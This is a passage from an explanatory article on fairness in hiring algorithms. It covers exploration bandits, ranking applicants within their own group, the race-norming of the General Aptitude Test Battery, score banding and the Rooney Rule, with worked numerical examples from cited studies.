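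Exploration does not aim at equal selection rates, and here the exploring model would have interviewed about 10% of Black and Hispanic applicants but only 5% of everyone else. The resulting impact ratio for everyone else is 0.48, below the four-fifths threshold. Hiding race, ethnicity and gender from the model brought the Black and Hispanic share of interviews close to their share of applications, but it also raised the Asian share from 43% to 63% and lowered the White share from 33% to 23%. The model had been giving Asian applicants smaller exploration bonuses because being Asian was common in the data, and without that information their work and education histories looked more unusual.

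The quota result is surprising because the quotas changed the groups' shares of interviews too little to explain it. Even if everyone displaced by the quotas would have been hired and none of their replacements were, the rate would have fallen only from 32% to about 15%. Li and colleagues attribute the result to applying the quotas within each batch of 100 applicants, which forced the model to choose about one Black or Hispanic applicant per batch, whether the batch contained several strong ones or none. An employer that fills all its places from one pool, as in the running example, wouldn't have this problem.

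### Outcomes the firm never saw

The exploring model chose about 550 Black and Hispanic applicants, while the recruiters interviewed only about 210 in the same period. Nobody knows how the applicants the recruiters rejected would have done in an interview, so Li and colleagues used three methods to deal with the missing outcomes.

The simplest comparison looked only at applicants who got an interview. The exploring model and a model of the recruiters' preferences each selected the half of this group it scored highest. The firm had hired 17% of the applicants selected only by the exploring model and 6% of those selected only by the recruiter model. This comparison uses real outcomes, but it leaves out everyone the recruiters screened out, perhaps for good reason.

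The hiring rates in the table come from reweighting. If a model often selects a type of applicant whom recruiters seldom interview, each interviewed applicant of that type counts for more in the average. This works if the recruiters knew nothing important that the data omit, which is fairly plausible here because they never met the applicants and saw mostly the same standardised information. But reweighting makes the result depend heavily on a few people, and fewer than 30 of the firm's hires in the whole dataset were Black or Hispanic.

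The last method relies on the firm's random assignment of applicants to recruiters, some of whom were much more lenient than others. It compares applicants who got an interview only because they drew a lenient recruiter. Among them, the firm hired 8.5% of those with high scores from the exploring model and 6.3% of those with low scores. The difference is in the same direction as the other results, but it is much smaller than the gap between 27% and 10%, and given the reported standard errors it could easily be due to chance. Stricter recruiters didn't choose better candidates than lenient ones, which supports the assumption behind the reweighting.

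The study therefore makes a good case that the recruiters chose poorly and that a model could have interviewed more Black and Hispanic applicants without getting worse results. It provides less evidence about the value of learning, because the exploring model could learn only from people whom the recruiters had also interviewed, and Li and colleagues saw no sign that either model learned during the 16 months. To study learning, they simulated a steady rise in the quality of Black applicants. The exploring model detected the change much sooner than the supervised one, which rarely selected Black applicants and so had little data on their results. When they simulated a fall instead, the exploring model sharply reduced the number of minority applicants it selected.

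Being hired also doesn't mean that someone will do well in the job. Li and colleagues had performance ratings for only 180 hires. Among these, the people whom recruiters would have preferred were less likely to get a top rating, and the exploring model's scores had no clear relationship with ratings.

### When ratings depend on who already works there

An exploration bonus corrects errors that come from having few records, but it doesn't correct biased records and can even entrench their bias. *On Mitigating Affinity Bias through Bandits with Evolving Biased Feedback* (Faw, Caramanis and Hoffmann, 2025) studies affinity bias, the tendency to favour people like oneself. In its model, people who are hired go on to evaluate later hires. A hire's rating equals their true merit, which is never observed, multiplied by a factor that rises with their group's share of past hires, plus noise.

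Suppose the bias factor is the group's share of past hires, and the small group makes up 2% of them but has higher merit, 0.6 against 0.4. Its hires would get an average rating of 0.012, compared with 0.392 for the large group's. An employer using UCB would try a few members of the small group, see poor ratings and return to the large group, raising that group's ratings further. Faw and colleagues prove that UCB's regret can grow in proportion to the number of rounds in this setting. If the employer knew the bias factor, it could correct the ratings by dividing by it, but in this example that would also multiply the noise in the small group's ratings by 50.

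The proposed solution is to hire from each group in turn, in equal numbers, and to drop a group only when its ratings fall clearly behind. Taking turns evens out the groups' shares of hires, so the bias gradually becomes the same for every group and their ratings can be compared fairly. Regret then grows only logarithmically with the number of rounds, even though the employer never sees true merit.

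This method would be hard to use for a very small group. It treats each group as a single option that is always available, but a group with six applicants can't supply half of all hires for long unless the employer takes nearly everyone who applies. The guarantee also requires the initial imbalance to be small compared with the logarithm of the number of rounds, and an employer that starts with 1,960 past hires from one group would be far from meeting that condition. The warning that exploration needs ratings independent of who already works at the firm still applies to small groups. Such ratings could include sales figures or blind-marked work samples.

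### Learning which model is fair

Some employers want to choose between scoring models, perhaps from competing vendors, while they are already screening applicants. *Bayesian Learning to Select Fair Classifiers* (Kher, Do and colleagues, 2026) treats each model as a slot machine whose payoff is the model's accuracy minus a penalty for the gap in selection rates between groups. It uses Thompson sampling, which draws a plausible value of each unknown at random from the current evidence and picks the model that looks best under those values. A model with an uncertain record is therefore sometimes tried because its draw happens to be favorable.

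The proven upper limit on regret includes a fairness term proportional to one over the square root of the smallest group's share. For a group with 6% of applicants, this term is nearly three times as large as for two equal groups, and for a group with 2% it is five times as large. The term is larger for smaller groups because fewer of the applicants a model scores show how it treats them. In the first example, only 6% of applicants do, whichever model the employer tries.

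In tests on seven datasets, Thompson sampling usually had the lowest regret after 50,000 rounds. With 10,000 rounds or fewer, a simpler method that picks the apparent best model 90% of the time and a random one otherwise was often better. Few employers screen 50,000 people for similar jobs, so the simpler method may suit most employers. None of the datasets concerned hiring. Kher and colleagues also assume that the correct answer eventually becomes known in every case, but an employer doesn't find out how rejected applicants would have performed. The employer can still calculate selection rates without that information, and so can learn about the fairness half of the payoff.

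### Who pays for exploration

One objection to exploration is that it disadvantages present employers and applicants to benefit later ones. The employer's expected loss in any round is the difference between its highest estimate for a candidate and its estimate for the person it hires instead. At the firm Li and colleagues studied, the five-point difference between the two models would mean about 110 fewer hires from 2,275 interviews under the exploring model. The difference wasn't statistically significant and had disappeared by the end of the period, but the exploring model had not overtaken the other. Exploration is an easy choice for a firm that would otherwise rely on its recruiters, but a firm that already uses a good supervised model has to accept a probable short-term loss for a gain that may take years.

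The harm to applicants is harder to justify, because those who lose a job to exploration don't benefit from what the employer learns. In the example above, the small group got more than its fair share of jobs while its bonus was large, so the employer rejected some better-qualified members of the large group. Exploration conflicts with meritocratic fairness in such cases.

But refusing to explore also harms present applicants. Under laissez-faire, a member of the small group with an x of 8 loses to someone with an x of 6 because two other members of the group had a bad year. This harm can fall on the same group indefinitely, while the harm from exploring falls on different people from round to round and shrinks as records accumulate. If the estimates are as unreliable as in this example, exploring seems better justified, provided that the bonus ends once the estimates are reliable.

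Not every fairness condition hinders exploration. *Optimal Learning in Fairness-Aware Contextual Bandits* (Xue, Wang and colleagues, 2026) requires that people with similar characteristics have similar chances of selection. A sharp cut-off violates this, so the employer has to choose partly at random among applicants near the boundary, which produces records on people whom a cut-off would have excluded. When characteristics vary continuously, the employer then needs no separate exploration bonus. But the random selection reaches only applicants near the boundary, and a badly underestimated group may be far below it.

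The case for exploring is weaker when the employer learns little from each hire. With the partial-pooling values used earlier (τ = 0.2 and σ = 1), the small group's average is still uncertain by about 0.124 units after 40 hires from the group. A 41st hire would reduce that uncertainty by less than 1%, and halving it would take about 195 more hires, or 195 rounds at one extra place per round. An employer in this position can't justify an extra place mainly by what it will learn about the group's average, though it may still learn something useful about which features predict success in the group.

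Employers risk less by exploring through interviews than through hires, because a disappointing interview takes only a few hours. Schumann, Lang and colleagues (2019), in *Making the Cut*, treat résumé screening, phone interviews and site visits as a bandit problem in which later stages require more resources but reveal more. In simulations with data from a large US graduate programme in computer science, their methods chose better cohorts or used fewer resources than the existing process. Here the employer explores to choose better among people who have already applied, so the benefit comes in the same round as the effort.

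## Ranking applicants within their own group

An employer can estimate only roughly from 40 past hires how a small group's average merit compares with everyone else's. It can avoid that comparison by ranking applicants within their own group and selecting those who rank highest. This completely corrects some errors, however large, but it also erases real differences between groups. Six applicants are also too few to show how high any of them stands within the group.

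### Relative rank

An applicant's relative rank is the share of their own group that scores below them. Let F_g(s) be the share of group g with a score of s or less, which statisticians call the group's cumulative distribution function. An applicant from group g with score s then has

relative rank = F_g(s).

The group here means everyone who might apply, not just this round's applicants. Someone who would outscore 90% of their group has a relative rank of 90%, whatever their score.

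Relative rank depends only on the order of scores within a group. If a model underrates every member of the small group by 0.6, or halves all their scores, their relative ranks stay the same. The ranks are also spread evenly from 0% to 100% in every group. The ten highest-ranked of 100 applicants therefore include an average of 0.6 members of a six-person group, the same as ten names drawn at random. Over time, selecting by relative rank achieves demographic parity by choosing each group's highest scorers.

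Ranking applicants within their own group also removes the need to choose between raw and reliability-adjusted scores, because the adjustment doesn't change the order within a group. In the earlier example with unequal noise, selecting by relative rank gives the same result as demographic parity.

Ranking applicants within their own group does not correct a model that puts the group's members in the wrong order. The shared model that relied on the timed test would still rank the small group's best test-takers highly within the group and pass over those with the best work samples.

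### When groups really differ

Kearns, Roth and Wu (2017), in *Meritocratic Fairness for Cross-Population Selection*, begin with the example of a university department that may hire three people in any subfield. Citation counts, publication standards and the style of recommendation letters vary between subfields, so the department can't compare candidates directly, but it can judge how strong each one is relative to others in the same subfield.

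Grazzi, Akhavan and colleagues (2022), in *Group Meritocratic Fairness in Linear Contextual Bandits*, add a different reason for ranking applicants within their own group. Some groups may perform less well because their members had less money for training, or may only appear to perform less well because of discrimination. If the records are biased, ranking within groups corrects for the bias. If lack of training has lowered performance, the employer hires some weaker workers, which it must justify on grounds other than accuracy.

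The table shows the results when an employer knows every applicant's merit but still selects ten of the 100 by relative rank. Merit has a standard deviation of 1 in both groups.

| Average merit of the small group | Places if selected by merit | Places if selected by relative rank | Total merit lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 below the large group's | 0.24 | 0.60 | 0.6% |
| Same as the large group's | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0 |
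| 0.5 above the large group's | 1.24 | 0.60 | 0.8% |

Relative rank does the employer little harm in each case, but it affects individual applicants more. If the small group's average is lower, the employer accepts members with a merit of 0.78 while rejecting applicants from the large group with a merit of up to 1.28. If the small group's average is higher, perhaps because only its strongest members apply, the group gets only half the places it would have won on merit. An employer that adopts relative rank to help a small group should check that the group isn't already outperforming the others.

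This loss of merit doesn't shrink as the employer learns. Grazzi and colleagues prove that when merit is distributed differently in two groups, always choosing the applicant with the highest relative rank can cause a total loss of merit proportional to the number of hires. If merit has the same distribution in both groups, choosing by relative rank and choosing by merit select the same applicants.

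### Six applicants and ten places

An employer doesn't know anyone's true relative rank. It can most obviously estimate rank from the applicants in the current round, but there are several ways to count, which give different results for the best of the six.

| Method of counting | Estimated rank of the best of 6 | Members of the large group ranked higher | Places for the small group |
|---|---|---|---|
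| Share at or below the applicant, including the applicant | 6/6 = 100% | 0 | 1 |
| Share below, plus half of the applicant's own share | 5.5/6 = 92% | 8 | 1 |
| Expected true rank | 6/7 = 86% | 13 | 0 |
| Share strictly below the applicant | 5/6 = 83% | 15 | 0 |

The small group's best applicant has an expected true rank of 6/7, or 85.7%, because six random draws divide the range from 0% to 100% into seven gaps of equal average size. By the same reasoning, the best of the 94 has an expected rank of 94/95, and the 13th best has 82/95, or 86.3%, just above the small group's best.

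All four methods are reasonable and used by statisticians, but none gives the small group its proportional share of 0.6 places per round. One of the group's six applicants ranks first in every round, so the group always gets one place under the first two methods and none under the other two. Over ten rounds, that means ten places or zero, instead of about six. The choice of method, which a programmer might make without noticing, therefore decides whether anyone from the group is ever hired.

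Being the best of six applicants is weak evidence of a person's standing in the whole group. With 95% probability, the true relative rank of the best of six lies between 54% and 99.6%, and the chance that this person belongs in the group's top tenth is only 47%. By contrast, the best of 94 almost certainly ranks above 96% of the whole group.

The employer can do better by comparing applicants with those from earlier rounds. With only one earlier round of six applicants from the small group, the method of counting still matters a great deal. The group would get about 0.86 places on average if the employer used the share at or below, and none if it used the expected rank. After 20 rounds, with 120 earlier applicants, the two methods would give 0.64 and 0.60 places. The Dvoretzky-Kiefer-Wolfowitz bound on the error in any estimated rank falls from 55 to 12 percentage points over the same period.

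This requires the employer to keep the applications of people it rejects. The 40 past hires are a poor substitute because they were the strongest applicants of their time and would make new applicants look weak. Earlier applicants are a fair standard only if the pool hasn't changed much. A recruitment drive that attracts stronger members of the group would raise the group's selection rate until the records included enough of these newer applicants.

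### Three strengths of fairness

Kearns and colleagues examine what an employer can promise applicants when it has to estimate their relative ranks from the pool. They define three versions of fairness, which differ in how much they leave to chance.

Ex-ante fairness requires that an applicant with a higher true relative rank has at least as good a chance of selection as one with a lower rank, averaged over all the pools they might face. Ex-interim fairness requires this for the actual pool, where the only remaining randomness comes from any lottery the employer uses. This must hold with high probability over possible pools. Ex-post fairness requires that nobody is selected if someone with a higher true relative rank is rejected.

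No rule can guarantee ex-post fairness, because that would require identifying the truly best applicants from a sample. Ex-ante fairness is easy when all groups have the same number of applicants, because the employer can take those with the highest observed ranks and break ties at random.

With 6 applicants in one group and 94 in the other, that simple rule can fail even the ex-ante test. Suppose the employer counts the best of each group as 100%. A member of the small group whose true rank is 80% has about a 33% chance of being the best of the six and getting a place. A member of the large group whose true rank is 88% has only about a 20% chance of getting one. If the employer uses expected ranks instead, even someone at the 99th percentile of the small group has no chance. Kearns and colleagues know of no rule for groups of unequal size that achieves ex-ante fairness with a smaller loss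 than ex-interim fairness requires.

### Why exact fairness becomes a lottery

Exact ex-interim fairness is possible, but Kearns and colleagues prove that it can force an employer to choose almost at random. Their proof uses two groups of m applicants each. Scores in each group are normally distributed with a known spread and an unknown average, which the employer can estimate only to within about 1/√m.

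Suppose an applicant from the first group scores slightly above that group's estimated average, and an applicant from the second group scores slightly further above theirs. The second applicant seems to rank higher relative to their own group, but a small error in either average could reverse the order. The employer can favour one of them only if it is nearly certain who ranks higher, so it must give both the same chance.

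By the same argument, the second applicant must get the same chance as someone in the first group who scores slightly higher still. A large pool nearly always has another person close enough to continue the chain, until it covers most of the applicants. All of them must get the same chance, although the employer can easily tell the top of the chain from the bottom. The average relative rank of those selected stays well below the best possible, however large the pool becomes. The proof covers cases where the number of places grows faster than √m.

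Such chains also arise without ranking within groups. Joseph, Kearns and colleagues, in *Better Fair Algorithms for Contextual Bandits*, compare applicants by merit itself and link any two whose confidence intervals overlap. Everyone in a chain has the same chance of selection. An applicant whose merit is very uncertain has a wide interval, which can join applicants who would otherwise be in separate chains, so a few members of a poorly understood group could make much of the selection random.

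### A noisy selection rule

To avoid a pure lottery, Kearns and colleagues relax the condition. A worse applicant may have a better chance than a better one, but by no more than a factor of e^ε, where the employer chooses ε. For ε = 1 the factor is 2.7. Their rule, FairTop, achieves this in four steps:

1. For each applicant, find p, the share of their own group that scores at least as high as they do. Low values are good, so the best of six has p = 1/6 and the best of 94 has p = 1/94.
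2. Calculate how uncertain that share is, as c = 9 × ln(2n/δ) × √(p/m). Here n is the total number of applicants, m is the number in the smallest group, and δ is the accepted probability that the guarantee fails.
3. Divide p by c, and add random noise from a Laplace distribution with scale 2/ε. This distribution has a sharp peak at zero and long tails, and the typical size of the noise equals the scale.
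4. Select the k applicants with the lowest results.

Dividing by the uncertainty ensures that a truly better applicant trails another by at most 1 before the noise is added. The noise blurs a difference of that size enough to limit the ratio between their chances to e^ε.

The uncertainty depends on the smallest group, even for applicants from a large one. In the running example, with δ = 0.05 and ε = 1, p/c ranges from 0.003 for the best applicant to 0.033 for the worst, while the typical noise is 2. The best applicant is therefore at most 3% more likely to be selected than the worst. The employer would do almost as well by choosing ten applicants at random, which would give its hires an average relative rank of 50%, compared with 95% without noise.

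The constants in the rule come from a proof and are very conservative. In simulations by Kearns and colleagues, with groups of 100 and 50 applicants, 15 places and ε = 10, no worse applicant was selected more than 1.56 times as often as a better one. The guarantee would have allowed a factor of about 22,000. But the average relative rank of those selected was about 20 percentage points below the best possible. Selecting the applicants with the highest observed ranks produced a smaller shortfall, although it picked exactly the right 15 people in only about 13% of trials.

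A variant of the rule sets one random threshold for each group and selects everyone who passes it. This variant never selects a lower-scoring applicant over a higher-scoring one from the same group, but the number of people selected varies. In the running example, each threshold would nearly always admit either the whole group or nobody.

These guarantees come with too large a loss for an employer with six applicants from one group. An extension to repeated selection is more useful. The employer compares each applicant with everyone who has applied so far, and the average loss per round shrinks in proportion to 1/√(mT) after T rounds of m applicants each. Six applicants a year for 20 years therefore count like a single group of 120.

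### Learning relative ranks from past applicants

Kearns and colleagues assume that the employer already has a score that orders each group correctly. Grazzi and colleagues let the employer learn the score as well. In each round, the employer hires one person and sees only that person's performance, as in the bandit problems of the previous section. A single linear model with d features predicts everyone's performance, but the weights can differ between groups because some features can apply to only one group.

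Their method, Fair-Greedy, works as follows:

1. The employer sets the strength of ridge regression's pull towards zero and the size of a small random disturbance.
2. In each round, it receives the applicants' features.
3. It divides the earlier rounds into a first and a second half.
4. From the people it hired in the first half, it estimates the model's weights by ridge regression. It adds the random disturbance, which prevents ties and shrinks over time.
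5. With these weights, it scores the current applicants and everyone who applied in the second half, hired or not.
6. It estimates each current applicant's relative rank as the share of second-half applicants from the same group who score no higher.
7. It hires the applicant with the highest estimated rank and breaks ties at random.
8. It records how that person performs.

Ranks can be estimated from applications alone, so the applications of rejected candidates are useful too. This helps with a small group, which supplies many more applicants than hires. Estimating the weights still requires performance records. If the weights are estimated on one half of the data and the ranks on the other, errors in the weights don't come from the sample that determines the ranks.

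Fair-Greedy needs no exploration bonus. When each of K groups has one applicant per round, each group's applicant is hired with probability 1/K, so the employer keeps getting records from every group. The two unlucky hires that nearly shut a group out in the previous section would do no harm under relative rank, because they shrank all the group's estimated scores in the same proportion and left their order unchanged.

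Grazzi and colleagues measure loss as the gap in relative rank between the person hired and the best available. With probability at least 1 − δ, the total after T rounds is of the order of

K³ × log^1.5(K/δ) + √(d × T × log(KT/δ)).

The second part grows with the square root of T, so the average loss per hire keeps shrinking. The first part covers the early rounds, before every group is sure to be hired often enough, and it can be very large. For two groups and δ = 0.05, the full formula allows the largest possible loss in each of the first 16,000 rounds. No employer would wait that long for a guarantee, but this is only an upper bound, so the method may work well much sooner.

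The proof also assumes that applicants from different groups are independent of each other, that merit varies continuously, and that each group's applicants come from the same distribution in every round.

### When one group rarely applies

Few employers get exactly one applicant from each group. In an extension, Grazzi and colleagues let K applicants arrive per round, each from one of G groups at random. The bound then depends on

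q_min = G × (probability that an applicant belongs to the smallest group).

If all groups are equally common, q_min is 1. If the smallest of six groups supplies 1% of applicants, it is 0.06. The bound has three terms, which are of the order of

- G × log(GT/δ) / (K × q_min)
- (KG)^1.5 × log^1.5(G/δ) / q_min^1.5
- √( d × T × log(GT/δ) / ((1 + K/G) × q_min) ).

The first two terms describe the early rounds, and the last dominates in the long run. For the 1% group, the last term is about 4 times as large as with equal groups, and the middle term is about 68 times as large. In the running example, which has two groups and a 6% minority, q_min is 0.12, the last term is about 3 times as large, and the middle term is about 24 times as large.

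A fourfold increase in the last term means that the employer needs about 17 times as many rounds to guarantee the same average loss. This is expected, because the 1% group supplies applicants at about one seventeenth of the rate it would if all six groups were the same size. These factors measure how much the guarantee weakens, not how much actual losses rise, and a real employer could lose far less than the guarantee allows.

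Early on, the method tends to favour a rare group. If a new applicant is compared with only five earlier ones from their group, they have a 1/6 chance of outscoring them all and getting an estimated rank of 100%. With 500 earlier applicants, the chance is 1/501. This unintended effect resembles an exploration bonus that fades as applications accumulate. For a job with ten applicants, it could easily give a newcomer from the rare group more than the one-in-ten chance of selection that equal treatment implies.

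Grazzi and colleagues tested the method on US census data. In each round they drew ten people at random from six ethnic groups and treated a linear estimate of income as merit. Fair-Greedy selected about the same percentage of each group. Two ordinary policies, one that always picked the highest estimated merit and one that added an exploration bonus, selected smaller percentages of four of the six groups. Fair-Greedy lost more merit than the first policy but less than random selection. Knowing the model's true weights would have helped it more than knowing each group's true distribution.

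The experiment doesn't test the method on very small groups. Grazzi and colleagues removed every ethnic group with fewer than 5,000 people in the data so that they could calculate true relative ranks accurately, which an employer can't do for a small group.

### The General Aptitude Test Battery

In the 1980s, the US government used relative rank on a large scale. The US Employment Service, which helps state agencies refer job seekers to employers, had the General Aptitude Test Battery, a test of cognitive, perceptual and motor skills. By 1980, research had convinced the agency that the test predicted performance in almost every job. But *The Science and Politics of Race-Norming* (Gottfredson, 1994) reports that, on average, Black applicants scored about one standard deviation lower than White applicants, and Hispanic applicants about half a standard deviation lower. The agency feared that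 employers would avoid a test with such unequal results.

It therefore converted each score into a percentile within the applicant's own group (Black, Hispanic or other) and referred people in order of percentile. For many skilled jobs, a raw score of 300 put a Black applicant at the 79th percentile, a Hispanic applicant at the 62nd and anyone else at the 38th. Employers saw the percentiles but not the applicants' groups or the size of the adjustment. Around 30 state agencies used the test on about 600,000 applicants a year, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Officials to Spend $6 Million on Study of Controversial Job Test*.

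In 1986 the Justice Department objected that ranking applicants within their own group was reverse discrimination. The two sides agreed to stop expanding the system until a committee of the National Research Council reviewed it. The committee's 1989 report, which includes the chapter *Recommendations for Referral and Score Reporting*, supported adjusting the scores.

The committee's argument rests on how weakly the test predicted performance, with an average correlation of about 0.3. It illustrates the problem with 91 White and 45 Black carpenters who had taken the test and received ratings from their supervisors:

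| | White carpenters | Black carpenters |
|---|---|---|
| Good workers who failed the test | 11 of 71 (15%) | 8 of 16 (50%) |
| People who passed the test but were poor workers | 9 of 69 (13%) | 5 of 13 (38%) |

In the first row, the test looks unfair to Black carpenters because it would have excluded half of the good ones. In the second, it looks too generous to them because those who passed did worse on the job than White carpenters who passed. Both rows correctly describe the same people. When groups differ in average score and the test predicts imperfectly, it can't be true both that people with equal scores have equal prospects in the job and that equally good workers have equal chances of passing.

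The committee put more weight on the good workers who failed the test. It compared ways of referring applicants, using a correlation of 0.2 between test scores and job performance from the studies that reported results by race. If the agency referred 20% of majority applicants, it would refer 4% of minority applicants using raw scores and 20% using within-group percentiles. Using percentiles would lower the overall correlation between scores and performance from 0.22 to 0.20, reducing the benefit of testing by about a tenth. If the test slightly overpredicted the performance of Black workers, as some data suggested, the reduction would be about a fifth. The loss matters more to an employer with 10 or 20 candidates for each job than to one with three.

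Within-group percentiles remove the whole gap m between two groups' average scores. The committee also described a smaller adjustment, which adds

(1 − r²) × m

to each score in the lower-scoring group, where r is the correlation between test and performance. If the same prediction holds for everyone, a group that scores m lower should perform r × m lower. That real difference in performance accounts for a gap of r² × m in test scores, and the adjustment removes the rest. With r = 0.3 it removes 91% of the gap, almost as much as relative rank does. With r = 0.8 it would remove 36%, and with a perfect test nothing. Relative rank is therefore close to this standard when a test is weak and far from it when a test is strong.

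Gottfredson objects that the committee presented a political choice as a scientific one. She points out that its standard treats everyone above a cut-off as equally good, although White workers above the cut-off tended to outperform Black workers above it. She adds that adjusted scores mostly benefit the highest scorers in a group, not the low scorers whom the test wrongly rejects. Both points are fair, but the second matters less to an employer, which would want the extra places to go to the people most likely to do well. On the first, the committee's figures can show what is lost by adjusting scores, but they can't determine which kind of fairness justifies that loss.

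### Where the percentiles came from

The committee also criticized the data behind the percentiles, which is the part of its report most relevant to small groups. The percentiles came from people already working in various jobs, not from applicants, and all the samples were drawn from whatever earlier studies were available. The data on Native Americans were especially weak. Across 72 jobs, the median gap between minority and majority averages was 0.85 standard deviations, but the gap was below 0.65 in a quarter of the jobs and above 1.10 in another quarter. Using the same conversion table for every job would therefore adjust too much for some jobs and too little for others.

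An employer that built its own table from 40 people would have a similar problem. Even if they were a random sample of applicants and the employer knew how widely scores were spread, it could easily misjudge the group's average by 0.3 standard deviations in either direction. An intended selection rate of 10% could then end up anywhere from about 6% to 17%. The error would also affect every applicant from the group in the same direction, in every hiring round, until someone updated the table.

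The committee suggested two ways to reduce the harm from adjusted scores. The first was to refer everyone who qualified by either raw score or within-group percentile, so that nobody lost a referral because of the adjustment. In its example, an employer that asked for four candidates would get six. This works for a shortlist that can grow, but not for a fixed number of jobs. The second was to report each person's percentile within their group, with the group named, alongside their chance of performing better than average. If the correlation between test scores and job performance is 0.3, someone at the 16th percentile of all test-takers still has a 38% chance, which should discourage employers from reading too much into small differences.

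The government dropped the system before trying either idea. Congress banned such adjustments in 1991, and that December the U.S. Department of Labor told the programmes it funded to stop using them.

### Score banding

Score banding is an alternative that doesn't compare people with their own group. The employer treats scores as tied if the difference between them could easily be measurement error, and chooses among the tied applicants by lot or by some other criterion. A common width for the band is

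1.96 × √2 × (standard error of measurement),

counted down from the top score. The factor √2 appears because both of the scores being compared contain error.

Suppose that merit and noise both have a variance of 1 for everyone, and that the scores underrate all six members of the small group by 0.6. The band is then 2.8 units wide and typically contains about 29 of the 100 applicants, one of them from the small group. The employer's choice of method has these effects:

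| Method | Places for the small group |
|---|---|
| Top ten scores | 0.3 |
| Lottery within the band | 0.35 |
| Preference for the small group within the band | 1.0 |

A lottery barely helps, because the small group is still underrepresented within the band. It also lowers the average merit of the hires by about a third, from 1.2 to 0.8, because the employer ignores most of the information in the scores. The committee similarly concluded that referring people at random from everyone above a minimum score made prediction much weaker without adding many minority referrals.

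Nearly all the benefit to the small group comes from preferring its members within the band, which limits how far down the ranking the preference can reach. This limit is somewhat arbitrary. An applicant just below the band is indistinguishable from most of the people in it, and is excluded only by the comparison with the top scorer. But extending the band to include everyone who might be as good as someone already in it would create the same chain of comparisons that turns exact fairness into a lottery.

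## Reserving places for a small group on the shortlist or among hires

An employer can also reserve places for the small group without changing anyone's score. It gives the reserved places to the group's highest scorers and fills the rest from the ranking as usual. If six of 100 applicants belong to the group and there are ten places, the group's proportional share is 0.6 of a place. Reserving one place gives the group more than its share, and reserving none may leave it without any.

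### Quotas, floors and the Rooney Rule

A quota on hires sets the number or share of jobs that must go to a group. A representation floor on a shortlist guarantees the group a minimum number of interviews but leaves the employer free to hire anyone it interviews. The Rooney Rule sets the smallest such floor, one interview. It is named after a 2002 National Football League rule that required teams to interview at least one minority candidate when hiring a head coach.

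A reserved interview is worth much less than a reserved job. If the ten places in the running example are interviews for a single job, and every finalist is equally likely to be hired, one reserved interview gives the group a 10% chance of getting the job. Only field evidence can show whether finalists are equally likely to be hired.

### When a reserved place raises quality

A reserved place can improve a selection if the employer underrates the group. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018), in *Selection Problems in the Presence of Implicit Bias*, worked out how large the bias has to be. Their model has n applicants from a large group and αn from a small one, so in the running example α is 6/94, or 0.064. Merit has the same distribution in both groups, a power law:

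P(merit ≥ t) = t^−(1+δ), for t ≥ 1.

A smaller δ gives a heavier tail, meaning that a few people have far more merit than everyone else. With δ = 1, one person in 100 has a merit of 10 or more, and one in 10,000 has a merit of 100 or more. Power laws fit data such as scientists' citations and performers' sales.

A committee judges the large group correctly but divides the merit of everyone in the small group by a bias factor β, which is greater than 1. It then picks the k applicants who look best. If all k come from the large group, the Rooney Rule makes the committee replace the lowest-ranked of them with the small group's best applicant. The committee has already judged that applicant to be worse, which is some evidence that they are. The rule therefore raises expected total merit only if

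E[best of the small group | A] > E[k-th best of the large group | A],

where A is the event that the small group's best applicant has less than β times the merit of the large group's k-th best.

For two places and a large pool, the condition becomes

α^(1−q) × [1 − (1 + 1/c)^(−q) × (1 + q/(1 + c))] > q × (1 + c)^(−1−q),

with q = δ/(1 + δ) and c = α × β^−(1+δ). The left side grows relative to the right as the bias increases, so for given α and δ there is at most one level of bias at which the rule starts to pay.

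If the committee ranks the whole small group below everyone else, the condition simplifies to α^(1−q) > q. The left side is the expected merit of the small group's best applicant as a fraction of that of the large group's best, and the right side is the same fraction for the large group's second-best. With δ = 1 and 6 applicants in the small group for every 94 in the large group, the left side is about a quarter and the right side is a half. Reserving one of two places therefore lowers quality, even though the committee would otherwise have chosen no one from the small group. With δ = 1, reserving a place would raise quality only if the small group had more than one applicant for every four in the large group. With 6 for every 94, δ would have to be below about 0.09, a tail so heavy that the second-best applicant in the large group has only about 8% of the best's expected merit.

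The outlook is better when there are more places, because the person displaced is weaker. Kleinberg and Raghavan's general formula covers only very short lists (about two places for a pool of this size), but the expected values for ten places are easy to calculate directly. With δ = 1 and complete exclusion:

| Places | Merit of the last person chosen from the large group | Merit of the best of the six | Change in total merit from reserving one place |
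|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8.6 | 4.4 | −16% |
| 5 | 4.7 | 4.4 | −0.6% |
| 10 | 3.2 | 4.4 | +2% |

With ten places and a less extreme bias, the reserved place raises total merit only if β is above about 2.4, meaning the committee sees less than 42% of the group's true merit. If there is no bias, the rule changes the selection in 52% of rounds, each time replacing a stronger applicant with a weaker one, but the average loss is under 1%.

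Even when the rule helps on average, most of its swaps bring in a weaker applicant than the one replaced. At the break-even bias of 2.4, this happens in about 58% of swaps, and occasional large gains make up for the frequent small losses. Under complete exclusion, it happens in 52% of swaps, whatever the distribution of merit. An employer that judged the rule by counting good and bad swaps could easily reach the wrong conclusion.

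The gains depend on merit having a heavy-tailed distribution. If merit is normally distributed, as in the earlier examples, the best of the six and the tenth-best of the 94 both have an expected merit of about 1.27. Reserving one of ten places then breaks even if bias would otherwise exclude the group completely, and loses merit if the bias is any milder. The loss is largest, at about 1.5% of total merit, when there is no bias. For most ordinary jobs, then, the case for a reserved place is that it sacrifices little merit, and an employer shouldn't expect it to improve the average hire.

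The model adds up the merit of everyone on the list, which is more appropriate when the employer hires all ten people than when it interviews ten to fill one job and hires the best. In the second case, the rule can never make the hire worse within this model, because it removes only the tenth-ranked finalist, whom the committee correctly placed below the other nine. With noisier scores, the rule can make the hire worse, because a finalist from the bottom of the list sometimes turns out to be the best. The earlier analysis of the Rooney Rule as a form of exploration found a lasting loss for that reason.

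### Estimating the bias from past hires

An employer doesn't know β, but Kleinberg and Raghavan show how to estimate it from past choices. If the employer has made m hires, one at a time from similar pools, and N of them came from the small group, the most likely value satisfies

β^(1+δ) = α × (m − N)/N.

The estimate is 1, meaning no bias, when the group's share of hires equals its share of applicants. Suppose a group makes up 6% of applicants and gets one of 50 hires, when its proportional share would be three. The right side is 3.1, and with δ = 1 the estimated bias is 1.8. But an unbiased employer would hire one or none from the group 19% of the time, so the evidence for any bias is weak. If no one from the group were hired, the estimate would be infinite. The method also treats the whole shortfall as bias, although some or all of it could come from a real difference in merit or from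 unequal noise.

### Floors based on a statistical test

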